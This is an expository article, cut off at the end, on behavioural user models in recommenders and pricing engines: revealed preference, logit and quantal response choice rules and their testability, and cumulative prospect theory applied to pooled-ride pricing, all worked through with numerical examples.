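# Behavioural models of users in learned systems that influence them

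## The loop between a learned system and its user

A behavioural user model describes how a person perceives, values and chooses among options, precisely enough for software to compute with. Learned systems, programs that engineers fit to data or train by reward, need such a model whenever they act on people. A recommender ranks videos by predicting which a person will watch, and a pricing engine sets a fare by predicting who will buy at that fare. The user model may be explicit, with equations and named parameters, or implicit in a neural network that predicts clicks.

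Most of the theory comes from economics and psychology, which usually try to explain how a person chooses from a given set of options. A learned system complicates this because it selects the options, records the choice and then selects again.

### One turn of the loop

When a user opens a video feed, the system already has a record of what she has watched, for how long, and what she liked. In the deployed recommender behind *RL4RS* (2021), a public dataset of logged recommendations, the record consists of 42 numbers for the user's profile and 64 for her click history.

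The system uses the record to score each candidate video, then shows a slate, a list of items offered together. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation study of recommenders that retrain on their own users' choices, the slate is simply the k items with the highest predicted relevance for the user at that moment. The rule that uses the record to choose the next slate is the policy, π. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, write it as $s_{t+1} \sim \pi(s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$, which means that the probabilities of the next slate depend on every slate s and every choice x up to time t.

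The user now watches one of the videos, scrolls past them all or closes the app. She can also search for something herself. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* models such independent choices separately.

The system logs what the user did and converts it into a reward, the number that engineers train the system to increase. *RL4RS* uses a simple formula. The log marks each of the nine items in a slate with a 1 or a 0 for the user's response, and the reward comes from multiplying each mark by the item's utility. Video platforms mostly reward engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, likes and viewing time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a component of YouTube's recommender that engineers trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. The component's main metric was watch time, and its second was the number of videos viewed.

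Engagement scores already contain assumptions about users' psychology. In *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026), engineers promoted videos that users were likely to "like" late in a viewing and discounted early likes, which they regarded as indiscriminate. This rule is a simple user model based on the assumption that people mean a like more when they have watched for a while first. In a month-long live test with tens of millions of daily users in each group, the engineers measured a 0.13% rise in watch time and a 3.5% rise in the interaction rate.

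In the last step of the loop, the system updates its model using users' responses. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a recommender that first makes recommendations to randomly selected users and fits a model of preferences to their ratings. It then repeatedly makes recommendations based on the model and retrains it on all the data so far. The YouTube component trained continuously, with a data lag of under 24 hours, so a video that someone watched on Monday night could affect recommendations on Tuesday night.

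*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) reduces the cycle to three arrows, from user to data, from data to model, and from model back to user. The last arrow, which a weather forecast lacks, means that what people see can alter their interests. What they see also determines the data, since the log mostly contains reactions to videos that an earlier policy selected. Deliberate randomness helps a little. At YouTube, random exploration on five percent of traffic brought a 0.07% gain in watch time for the same volume of data.

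A policy's planning horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards. Suppose a user would watch clip A for three minutes and then leave for the night, but would watch clip B for two minutes and come back later for another four. A myopic policy, which counts only the next choice, shows A, while a policy with a horizon of several hours shows B. The YouTube component counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours.

The same loop runs in systems unrelated to video. A pricing engine's action is a price, the user buys or leaves, and the reward is revenue. A lender's classifier refuses a loan and gives an explanation, and the applicant changes something and applies again. A chatbot's action is a reply, and the user's rating or next message goes into the log.

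### Preference, utility and what choices reveal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as preferring X to Y. Utility represents preferences as numbers, with the higher number for the preferred option. Earlier economists used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could accurately measure such amounts, and economists came to treat preference as basic and utility as its numerical representation.

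In the standard theory, a rational chooser picks the option with the highest utility. When outcomes are uncertain, the chooser picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the example of a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances. If utility is money, the bet is worth €5, and its worth falls to zero if the chance of losing rises to two thirds. The theory requires the chooser to have complete information about the options, foresee their consequences perfectly, and be able to solve the resulting optimisation problem.

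A platform can observe its users' choices but not their preferences. Inferring preferences from choices relies on the revealed-preference assumption, that people choose what they prefer. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from some set that also contains Y. The weak axiom of revealed preference adds a consistency test. If a user picks a cooking video from a slate that also contains a football video, then, ties aside, she should never pick the football video from another slate that contains both.

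People fail the test for sensible reasons. In one counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor chooses to stay at a friend's house for tea rather than go home, but leaves when the friend offers a choice between tea and cocaine. The visitor learns something about the friend from the extra option, and a user can learn something about a platform from the videos it offers in the same way.

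A more damaging objection is that people choose things they do not want. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) describes a smoker who tries to quit and fails. A model that assumes rationality may infer that the smoker's true preference is to smoke. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or hoped someone would take the bowl away. Kleinberg et al. argue that online platforms' user models rely on the revealed-preference assumption, and that it can mislead even a platform whose only aim is its users' happiness.

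In their model, the user's deliberate side, system 2, gets an average value v from each video, compared with a value W for whatever else she could be doing. After each video, she still wants more with probability q. If she had only this side, revealed preference would work, because longer sessions would come from a higher q, and a higher q means a happier user. But she also has an impulsive side, system 1, which responds to each video with probability p. When it does, she goes on to the next video whether or not she has had enough.

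As an invented example, let v = 1.2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. She wants ten videos on average and gains 0.2 from each, so a visit is worth 2 to her. With p = 0.5, she watches one more video on average after she has had enough. This lengthens the session from ten videos to eleven and halves its value to her, from 2 to 1. With p = 0.75, she watches three surplus videos on average and the visit leaves her worse off by 1, so a user who foresees this stays away. Until she quits, the platform measures only rising engagement.

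Sessions can also lengthen because q has gone up, in which case the user is better off. Kleinberg and colleagues show that session length alone cannot distinguish this case from the bad one. Their result is theoretical and does not indicate how common the bad case is.

The obvious alternative is to ask people what they want. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that recommender engineers have largely given up on ratings and other stated preferences because these predict behaviour less well. That is a good reason to drop them when predicting behaviour, but a weak one when checking whether behaviour matches what people want. However, people may misreport their preferences, and the wording of a question can sway their answers.

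Even a person with perfect self-control falls short of rational choice, because information and computation are limited. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing "economic man" with a chooser who has only the knowledge and computing capacity that people have, an idea he later named bounded rationality. One of his simplifications reduces utilities to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. For example, someone selling a house settles on an acceptable price, say 15,000 dollars, and takes the first offer that reaches it. This greatly reduces the search needed. Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two middle-game chess positions, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows roughly $10^{24}$ variations, and had to examine fewer than 100 in each.

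A person who scrolls through a feed until something looks good enough behaves like the house seller. Her click shows that the video passed her threshold, but gives no information about the videos she never reached. A system that treats the click as a choice of the best item on the slate will therefore infer her preferences incorrectly.

### The five parts of a user model

The smoker, the visitor and the scroller each break a different assumption, which is a reason to take the user model apart.

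One part of a behavioural model describes what the user perceives. Simon distinguished the full set of alternatives from the subset that a person considers. On a video feed, this part covers which thumbnails the user notices and what she expects the videos to contain.

Another part is valuation. Carroll and colleagues represent the user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, here written $u_t$, and describe each video by a list x of the same length. The value of the video is $u_t^\top x$, the sum of the products. A user with a weight of 0.8 on cooking and 0.2 on football gets 0.8 from a pure cooking video and 0.5 from one that is half of each. Prospect theory values outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, and adds a loss aversion factor λ that makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain.

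The choice rule turns these values into probabilities of choosing. Under strict maximisation the best option gets probability 1. Under the logit rule better options are more likely but never certain, and the precision β sets how much more likely: at 0 the user picks at random, and large values approach maximisation. (Papers on security games, where a defender allocates guards against an attacker, often write λ for this precision. It has nothing to do with loss aversion.)

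Users also change, and Carroll and colleagues model this by giving each user an internal state $z_t$, which includes her preferences. Her next state depends on the current one and on the slate she has just seen. Franklin and colleagues stress that preferences lead to behaviour and that behaviour often gives rise to new preferences. Engagement scores don't measure these changes, so, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as she stayed engaged.

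The last part of the loop is the user's beliefs about the system. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, each slate changes what the user expects later slates to contain, and that expectation affects how her preferences shift. Real users can act on such beliefs more directly, for instance by skipping a video they would enjoy so that the feed doesn't fill up with similar ones.

The standard rational model, in which one person with stable preferences chooses from a given menu, specifies three of these parts and holds two constant.

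| Part of the user model | In a video feed | Standard rational model |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which videos she notices and what she expects of them | Filled: she considers every option and knows its outcomes or their probabilities |
| Valuation | What each video is worth to her | Filled: a utility function |
| Choice rule | How those values lead to a pick | Filled: the highest expected utility wins |
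| Change of state | How watching alters her tastes, mood or habits | Constant: the same preferences before and after |
| Beliefs about the system | What she thinks a click will do to later slates | Constant: later menus do not depend on her choice |

The last row follows more from the model's conventions than from rationality. A perfectly rational user who knew how the feed worked would take that into account when choosing. The model leaves this out because it describes a choice from a menu that does not react to what the user chooses.

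User models can go wrong in three ways. A model with the wrong valuation or choice rule mispredicts what a user will pick from the current slate, even if nothing about her changes. A model that omits dynamics may predict today's pick well and still be wrong about the same user next month, because the slates in between have changed her. A model that omits anticipation treats a click, or the lack of one, as a plain sign of taste even when the user acted with the system's reaction in mind.

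## Quantal response: choosing better options more often

Strict maximisation is a brittle choice rule for software that has to predict people. Suppose a user values a cooking video at 1.00 and a football video at 0.99. A strict maximiser would pick cooking every time, so a single football click would refute the model. Under quantal response, a person picks better options more often than worse ones but may pick any of them. ("Quantal" is an older statistical term for a choice among separate options, such as train or bus.)

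The usual form is the logit rule. If option i has utility $U_i$, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta U_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta U_j)}$$

where the sum runs over every option on offer and β is the precision. Take two options with utilities 1 and 0. At β = 0 both exponentials equal 1, and the better option has probability 0.50. At β = 1 its probability is 2.72/3.72, or 0.73, and at β = 3 it is 20.1/21.1, or 0.95.

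Dividing option i's probability by option j's gives the odds, $\exp(\beta(U_i - U_j))$. The odds depend only on the difference in utility, so adding 10 to every option's utility doesn't change them. At β = 3, the user with the nearly equal videos picks cooking 51% of the time.

### Where the formula comes from

The idea started in the psychology of perception. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes experiments in which subjects judge which of two lights is brighter. Subjects seldom err when one light is much brighter, but their accuracy falls towards one half as the difference shrinks. One explanation is that subjects perceive each light's true brightness plus a random error.

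Random utility models apply this to choice. The person picks the option with the highest perceived utility, $U_i + \varepsilon_i/\beta$. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ can represent a misjudgement, or something that matters to her but the modeller left out, such as her mood. With two options, she picks option 1 whenever $\beta(U_1 - U_2)$ exceeds $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$, so the choice probability depends on the distribution of $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$.

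The logit rule follows if each ε is an independent draw from an extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, a lopsided bell curve. As the statistician Germán Rodríguez notes, the difference between two such draws has a logistic distribution, with cumulative distribution function $F(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Substituting $\beta(U_1 - U_2)$ for $x$ gives the logit rule for two options. With more than two options, the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides *Multinomial logit* compare option 1 with the best of the others. The maximum of several Gumbel variables is also Gumbel, so the other options can be treated as one option with utility $V^*$, where $\exp(\beta V^*) = \sum_{j \geq 2} \exp(\beta U_j)$, and the two-option formula applies.

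The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had derived the formula in 1959 without any noise terms. He assumed only that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. The economist Daniel McFadden built on Luce's work and developed the statistical methods for fitting the formula to data. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of the field, McFadden (1976) recalls that he developed his approach in response to a problem in analysing highway route decisions that the graduate student Phoebe Cottingham was working on.

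The logit rule can also be derived from the effort of choosing exactly. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, describe a person who chooses probabilities to maximise β times her expected utility plus the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The solution is the logit rule. The formula can therefore describe someone who misperceives, someone with unrecorded reasons, or someone who finds it an effort to be exact, and a good fit to choice data doesn't show which.

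### Boltzmann-rational users and recommenders

Reinforcement learning researchers call a person who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational. The name comes from the Boltzmann distribution in physics, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. In the choice rule, utility replaces negative energy and 1/β replaces temperature.

The only change is in what counts as utility. In a sequence of decisions, U becomes Q(s, a), the total reward that a person can expect if she takes action a in situation s and carries on from there:

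$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q(s,a'))}$$

Suppose someone decides at midnight whether to watch another episode. The episode is worth 2 to her now and the tiredness tomorrow is worth −3, so watching has a Q of −1 and going to bed has a Q of 0. At β = 1 she watches with probability 0.27. This is a generous picture of her because it assumes that she weighs tomorrow's tiredness correctly and errs only in the final choice.

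Recommenders often use the same expression, called softmax, to predict which item a user will pick from a slate. The viewer in the previous section valued a pure cooking video at 0.8 and a half-cooking, half-football one at 0.5. With β = 5, she picks the cooking video over the mixed one with probability 0.82. Designers commonly add leaving the app as another option with its own utility, so that the probabilities cover every outcome.

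McFadden estimated the rule by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Engineers do the same when they train a softmax by minimising "cross-entropy loss". McFadden's version is easier to fit than a deep network because, when utility is a weighted sum of known features, the likelihood surface has a single peak, so a computer can find the best weights reliably.

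### When everyone is noisy

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the rule from one person choosing among fixed options to games, where an option's value depends on what other players do, and they make errors too. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities are a noisy response to expected payoffs, which are calculated from the other players' actual choice probabilities. The equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that calculating payoffs from these probabilities and applying the choice rule to those payoffs gives the same probabilities again.

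In matching pennies, one player (Row) wants to match and the other (Column) wants to avoid a match. Goeree and colleagues study a version in which one match pays Row nine times as much as the other match. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let q be the probability of Up and p the probability of Left. Up earns Row 10p − 1 on average and Down earns 1 − 2p, a gap of 12p − 2. Column's gap in favour of Left is 2 − 4q. With the logit rule and β = 1 for both players, an equilibrium has to satisfy two equations at once:

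$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(12p-2)}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-4q)}}$$

The solution is q ≈ 0.759 and p ≈ 0.262. As a check, p = 0.262 gives Row a gap of 1.14, so Row plays Up with probability 0.76, and q = 0.759 gives Column a gap of −1.04, so Column plays Left with probability 0.26. This is the only solution, because q rises with p in one equation and p falls with q in the other, so the curves cross once. If the players take turns responding, starting from even odds, they do not reach this solution. The probability of Up swings to 0.98, then 0.38, and keeps swinging.

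In the Nash equilibrium, where both players maximise perfectly, each player must instead leave the other indifferent, which requires q = 1/2 and p = 1/6. Row's prize doesn't affect how often Row plays Up, because q depends only on Column's payoffs. If the prize were 1 instead of 9, both theories would predict even odds for both players. Raising it to 9 leaves the probability of Up at 0.50 in the Nash equilibrium but increases it to 0.76 in the noisy one. Goeree and colleagues report that several laboratory studies of such games found this kind of increase.

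Noise in players' choices can compound when each player responds to the other's noise. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each name a sum of money, both receive the lower sum, and whoever named it gets a bonus at the other's expense. Perfect maximisers undercut each other down to the minimum. For some sizes of the bonus, the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability on sums near the maximum, because a player who expects the other to be imprecise has little reason to name a low sum.

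McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as noise vanishes, and that in almost all games it approaches a particular one. When one side is software, only the human's choices need to be modelled as noisy. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) define equilibria with noise on only one side in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*.

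### What the rule assumes

Luce's requirement that other options leave the odds between two options unchanged is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it fails when options resemble each other. In the classic example, half of a town's commuters take the train, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus. If the blue bus stops running, its passengers would presumably switch to the red bus, leaving an even split between train and bus. But the logit rule keeps the odds of train to red bus at two to one, so it predicts that two thirds will take the train.

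The same error matters on a video feed. Suppose a football video and leaving the app have equal utility, so that a user shown only that video leaves half the time. The logit rule predicts that she would leave only one time in ten if the slate contained nine near-copies of the video. A recommender that optimised against this prediction would pad its slates with duplicates.

Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed normally distributed noise that can be correlated across options. If whatever draws a commuter to the red bus also draws her to the blue one, the two buses compete mainly with each other. Two years earlier, McFadden had judged such models easy to compute for three options, demanding for four or five, and impractical beyond that. Computers have since removed much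 of this obstacle, but independence is still useful for huge catalogues because choices within any subset of the options follow the logit rule, so an engineer can estimate utilities from part of the catalogue.

In this model, errors also become rarer as the stakes rise. Doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling β. At β = 1, a person choosing between $2 and $1 takes the larger sum 73% of the time, and one choosing between $200 and $100 practically never errs. That seems right for plain sums of money, but people's misjudgements often grow with the amounts. Goeree and colleagues remark that a 25-cent error is unlikely when a decision involves pennies and common when it involves hundreds of dollars. They cite experiments by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred and choices stayed just as variable.

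Another rule that Luce derived fits those data better. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to a power of its payoff, so only the ratios between payoffs matter. With a power of 1, the person takes the larger sum two times in three in both cases.

A β estimated in one setting may not fit another. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that most experimental papers estimate a new β for each treatment, that a formal test rejected a fixed β, and that the best β also changes as players gain experience. A user may therefore need a different β in her first week on a platform than a year later.

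The rule cannot represent systematic bias either. With two options, it never gives the worse one a probability above one half, however low the precision β. If a user picks the worse of two videos 70% of the time, on impulse or because it sits at the top of the screen, no non-negative β reproduces her behaviour. An analyst who doesn't know her true utilities will usually miss the bias and infer that she values the top video more. The later discussion of inferred rewards covers the consequences of this error.

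Choice data cannot separate β from the scale of utility. A user with utilities 3 and 0 and a β of 1 behaves exactly like one with utilities 1 and 0 and a β of 3. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that when utility is a weighted sum of features, β multiplies every weight, and choices reveal only the products. Researchers usually set β to 1, so the estimated weights include its effect. If one group of users has larger estimated weights than another, they may care more about the features, or they may choose more carefully.

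A value of β is therefore interpretable only when the utility scale is stated. Wu and colleagues collect estimates from human experiments, with utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Some estimates of β are 7.6, and others fall between 4 and 16. At 7.6, a person choosing between the best and worst possible outcomes almost never picks the worst, but picks the better of two options that differ by 0.1 in utility only 68% of the time.

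### Can data refute the equilibrium?

By the early 2000s, quantal response equilibrium had fitted behaviour that Nash equilibrium could not explain in auctions, bargaining and coordination games. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong argued in 2004 that quantal response equilibrium should replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. Haile and colleagues asked how strongly the good fit supported the model. They proved that in a single game, any pattern of behaviour that gives every action some chance of being played is a quantal response equilibrium under some distribution of noise.

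Even with one person and two options, a suitable choice of noise can account for someone usually picking the worse option. Suppose the options are worth 1 and 2, and a person picks the worse one 90% of the time. The better option has no noise. The noise on the worse option is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero as the theory requires. The worse option then appears to be worth 3 nine times out of ten, and the person picks it each time it does.

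To extend this to a game, one computes what each action would earn against the players' observed behaviour, then builds suitable noise for each player in turn. Haile and colleagues showed that requiring the noise to be independent across actions, or to have the same distribution for every action, makes little difference. The data can contradict the model only if one imposes both conditions.

Nearly all applications impose both, because they use the logit rule. Haile and colleagues acknowledged that this can severely restrict the predictions, especially in games with many actions, but recommended checking how severely in each case. In one of McKelvey and Palfrey's own games, with three actions per player, the logit equilibrium gives one action almost no probability and allows nearly any split between the other two that gives the better one at least half. A close fit there is weak evidence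 for the logit form, because much looser assumptions would fit about as well.

Goeree and colleagues wrote their paper in reply to an earlier draft of this critique. They proposed to drop the noise and restrict the choice probabilities directly, through four conditions that define a regular quantal response equilibrium:

- every action has some probability;
- probabilities change smoothly with payoffs;
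- an action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same;
- an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower.

The noise of +2 and −18 breaks the last condition, since it makes the worse option the likelier one.

These conditions specify no formula, but they still restrict how people can play. In the matching pennies game above, they require Row to play Up at least half the time and Column to play Left between one sixth and one half of the time. Only a sixth of all possible combinations meet both requirements. The conditions also require Row to play Up more often whenever Row's prize rises. If Row players in an experiment played Up less often when their prize rose, the result would refute every regular equilibrium. In this game, the logit rule adds no restrictions if each player may have a separate β, because it can then produce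 any combination that the conditions allow. If both players share one β, the rule can produce only the combinations along a curve.

The last condition may not always hold. Goeree and colleagues describe three options worth 1, 2 and 3 on average, with large noise on the worst and tiny noise on the other two. The option worth 2 is almost never chosen, because the option worth 3 nearly always has a higher value even after noise is added, but the worst option is chosen a substantial share of the time. On a feed, a video that some people love and most dislike could draw more clicks than one that everyone finds fairly good. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence for such reversals in experiments, but those experiments did not use feeds with millions of different people.

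Haile and colleagues regarded comparisons between games as the most promising test of quantal response. If the noise keeps the same distribution when payoffs change, then a change in payoffs must shift behaviour in a predictable direction. When a player's actions are ranked by how much their expected payoffs have risen, the combined probability of the top one, two or more must not fall. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) later developed a statistical test of this general kind that does not require the analyst to know the distribution of the noise.

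The objection also applies to single users. If a platform always showed everyone the same slate, we could infer nothing about utilities from the click rates without an assumption about noise. Real platforms constantly vary their slates, which helps only to the extent that the noise stays the same from one slate to the next.

### Noisy actions, wrong beliefs and costly attention

In a quantal response equilibrium, players act imprecisely but hold correct beliefs about how others behave. Level-k models instead assume that players respond perfectly to beliefs that may be wrong. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player responds perfectly to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the matching pennies game, a level-1 Row player expects even odds and picks Up, a level-2 Column player foresees this and picks Right, and a level-3 Row player foresees that and picks Down. In the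 closely related cognitive hierarchy model, each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels.

The two approaches can be combined. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer let β differ between players and consider players who systematically underestimate how precisely others respond to payoffs. Cognitive hierarchy is a special case of their model.

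Rational inattention explains why choices are noisy. A person could find out exactly how good each option is, but that takes effort, so she stops when learning more isn't worth it. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that, under a standard measure of this effort, her choices follow a logit rule that also weights each option by how often she picks it in general. Suppose she opens a familiar app eight times out of ten and a rival the other two. On a day when the rival is better by 1, with β = 1, she still opens the familiar app with probability 0.60, compared with 0.27 under the plain logit rule.

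## Prospect theory and its use in pricing

Prospect theory changes the utilities that the logit rule takes as given and adds noise to. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979 to explain why people's choices between gambles depart from expected utility. Engineers later used their 1992 revision, cumulative prospect theory, to set prices.

### Gains, losses and distorted probabilities

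Prospect theory counts gains and losses from a reference point, R, so a $15 fare is a $5 loss to someone who expected to pay $10 and a $5 gain to someone who expected to pay $20. Writing x for the outcome minus R, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used this value function:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{a} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{a} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

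Here λ is the loss aversion factor. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, represents people's lower sensitivity to changes further from the reference point, so the step from $10 to $20 matters more than the step from $110 to $120. The 1992 estimates are a = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, which give winning $100 a value of 58 and losing $100 a value of −129.

The exponent also explains why people gamble to avoid a sure loss. Losing $50 for certain has a value of −70. A 50% chance of losing $100 has a value of −65 even with undistorted probabilities, so the gamble looks better.

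People also distort probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman replaced each probability p with a weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated γ, the parameter that sets the curvature of the probability weighting function, at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, a 5% chance counts as 13%, an even chance as 42%, and a 95% chance as 79%.

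The value function and the weights together produce a fourfold pattern. The table gives the sure amount that the median subject judged equal in value to each gamble.

| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Win $100 | $14 | $78 |
| Lose $100 | −$8 | −$84 |

The gambles have expected values of $5, $95, −$5 and −$95. People therefore overpay for a small chance of winning, as with lottery tickets, and for protection against a small chance of losing, as with insurance. They also give up money to make a likely gain certain, and take risks to avoid a likely loss. Of the 25 subjects, 22 showed the whole pattern.

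A test on 156 money managers shows more directly that people don't treat probabilities as expected utility requires. The managers could take $25,000 for certain or a gamble on the next day's Dow Jones index. The gamble paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Most (68%) chose the certain $25,000. Tversky and Kahneman then removed the $25,000 for a rise below 30 from both options. Under expected utility, removing the same payoff from both shouldn't change anyone's choice, but 77% now chose the gamble. The chance of a 30-to-35-point rise mattered more when it was all that kept the gamble from being a guaranteed gain.

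### The cumulative form

In the 1979 version, each outcome's probability gets its own weight, which gives wrong results when there are many outcomes. For example, a lottery might pay $91, $92 and so on up to $100, each with a 10% chance. On the curve above, 10% counts as 0.186, so the ten weights add up to 1.86, and the lottery looks better than $100 in cash. Kahneman and Tversky originally assumed that people discard such plainly inferior options before evaluating anything.

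The cumulative version fixes the problem by weighting ranks, an idea that Tversky and Kahneman took from the economists John Quiggin and David Schmeidler. The value of a gamble is $\sum_i \pi_i v(x_i)$, and the decision weight $\pi_i$ (unrelated to the policy π) is

$$\pi_i = \begin{cases} w^+(P(X \ge x_i)) - w^+(P(X > x_i)) & \text{for gains} \\ w^-(P(X \le x_i)) - w^-(P(X < x_i)) & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

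For gains, one assigns weights starting from the best outcome. In the lottery, $100 gets a weight of w(0.1) = 0.19, $99 gets w(0.2) − w(0.1) = 0.07, and the lowest prize, $91, gets 0.29. The ten weights now add up to 1, and the highest and lowest prizes get the most weight. For losses, one starts from the worst outcome.

The estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each received $25 for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed each of 56 gambles beside seven sure amounts, then narrowed the range to find the amount the student considered equivalent to the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the parameters to each student separately and reported the medians.

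A set of median parameters may not describe any one person. The same students also said how much they would have to stand to win to accept an even chance of losing $100. Their median answer was $202, but the median parameters, used together, imply $274.

### From an uncertain ride to a fare

*Cumulative Prospect Theory Based Dynamic Pricing for Shared Mobility on Demand Services* (Guan, Annaswamy and Tseng, 2019) applies the theory to pooled rides. A pooled car may pick up other passengers on the way, so a rider can't be sure how long she will wait or ride. The platform offers her a route and a fare, and she either accepts or takes a direct UberX ride instead.

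They start with an ordinary utility for each possible trip:

$$u = -0.06\,t_{\text{walk}} - 0.04\,t_{\text{wait}} - 0.08\,t_{\text{ride}} - 0.18\,\text{fare} - 1.70$$

Times are in minutes and the fare is in dollars. UberX has its own coefficients. The value function and the decision weights then turn the pooled ride's range of utilities into one subjective value, $U$. The value function also turns the utility of the sure alternative into a subjective value, $A$. The logit rule gives the probability of acceptance, $e^{U}/(e^{U}+e^{A})$.

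Suppose a pooled ride costs $10, has the walking, waiting and riding times from their example, and has an even chance of a delay that adds four minutes each to the wait and the ride. Its utility is −5.26 if it is on time and −5.74 if it is late, or −5.50 on average. UberX costs $14.79, is faster and has a utility of −4.67. A passenger who follows expected utility and the logit rule accepts the pooled ride 30% of the time.

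Now suppose that she uses UberX as her reference point, so UberX has a value of zero. The pooled ride is then a loss of 0.59 if it is on time and 1.07 if it is late, with values of −1.42 and −2.39. Guan and colleagues' weighting curve is milder than the one above, and under it an even chance counts as 0.487. The weighted sum is −1.89, so she accepts the pooled ride with probability $1/(1+e^{1.89})$, or 13%.

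Another passenger has settled on pooling and uses the average pooled ride as her reference. Arriving on time is a gain of 0.24, with a value of 0.28, and arriving late is a loss of 0.24, with a value of −0.64. The weighted sum of these values is −0.17. Relative to the same reference, UberX is a gain of 0.83, with a value of 0.85. She accepts the pooled ride 26% of the time, twice as often as the previous passenger, although the journey, the fare and the alternative are the same.

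The platform would have to cut the fare to about $7.70 for 26% of passengers who compare the ride with UberX to accept it. In this model, changing the reference point is worth about $2.30 a ride.

The risk of delay has little effect on this result, since a pooled ride that always took the average time would also get 13% acceptance from the passenger who compares it with UberX. Her acceptance would be about 30% if the model did not multiply the ride's shortfall by 2.25 before applying the logit rule. A higher precision β would lower acceptance in much the same way as this multiplier, so the two would be hard to tell apart in data on such passengers' choices.

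Guan and colleagues prove that acceptance always falls as the fare rises, whether the reference is fixed, such as UberX, or depends on the fare, such as the average pooled ride at the quoted price. When the reference depends on the fare, a higher fare shifts the ride's outcomes and the reference by the same amount, so the ride's subjective value stays at −0.17 and acceptance falls only because UberX looks better. In both cases each fare gives a different acceptance probability, so the platform can choose the probability it wants and calculate the fare that produces it.

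They also prove that any uncertain ride, judged against its own average, has a negative value once λ is large enough. In the example above, any λ above 1 is enough. In their simulation, with λ = 2.25, passengers with this reference point accepted less often than expected-utility passengers at fares between about $11 and $20. Guan and colleagues suggest rebates or subsidies to make up for the perceived loss. (Their dollar range relies on utilities that differ from those their listed coefficients give, so it doesn't carry over to the $10 example.)

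Across four distributions of delay, acceptance was at least as high when the reference was the ride's own average as when it was UberX. Guan and colleagues see this as part of the reason keeping customers is easier than winning them from a competitor. The fourfold pattern was less robust, and with the full value function it held only at some fares.

The target acceptance probability depends on how busy the cars are, because everyone waits longer if too many people accept. In *Towards Dynamic Pricing for Shared Mobility on Demand using Markov Decision Processes*, Guan, Annaswamy and Tseng (2020) use a controller that chooses this probability for each request to keep the average wait near a set value. They prove that the best choice is always the highest or lowest probability allowed, because the expected reward is linear in the probability, so the controller makes each passenger either the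 most or the least tempting offer it can.

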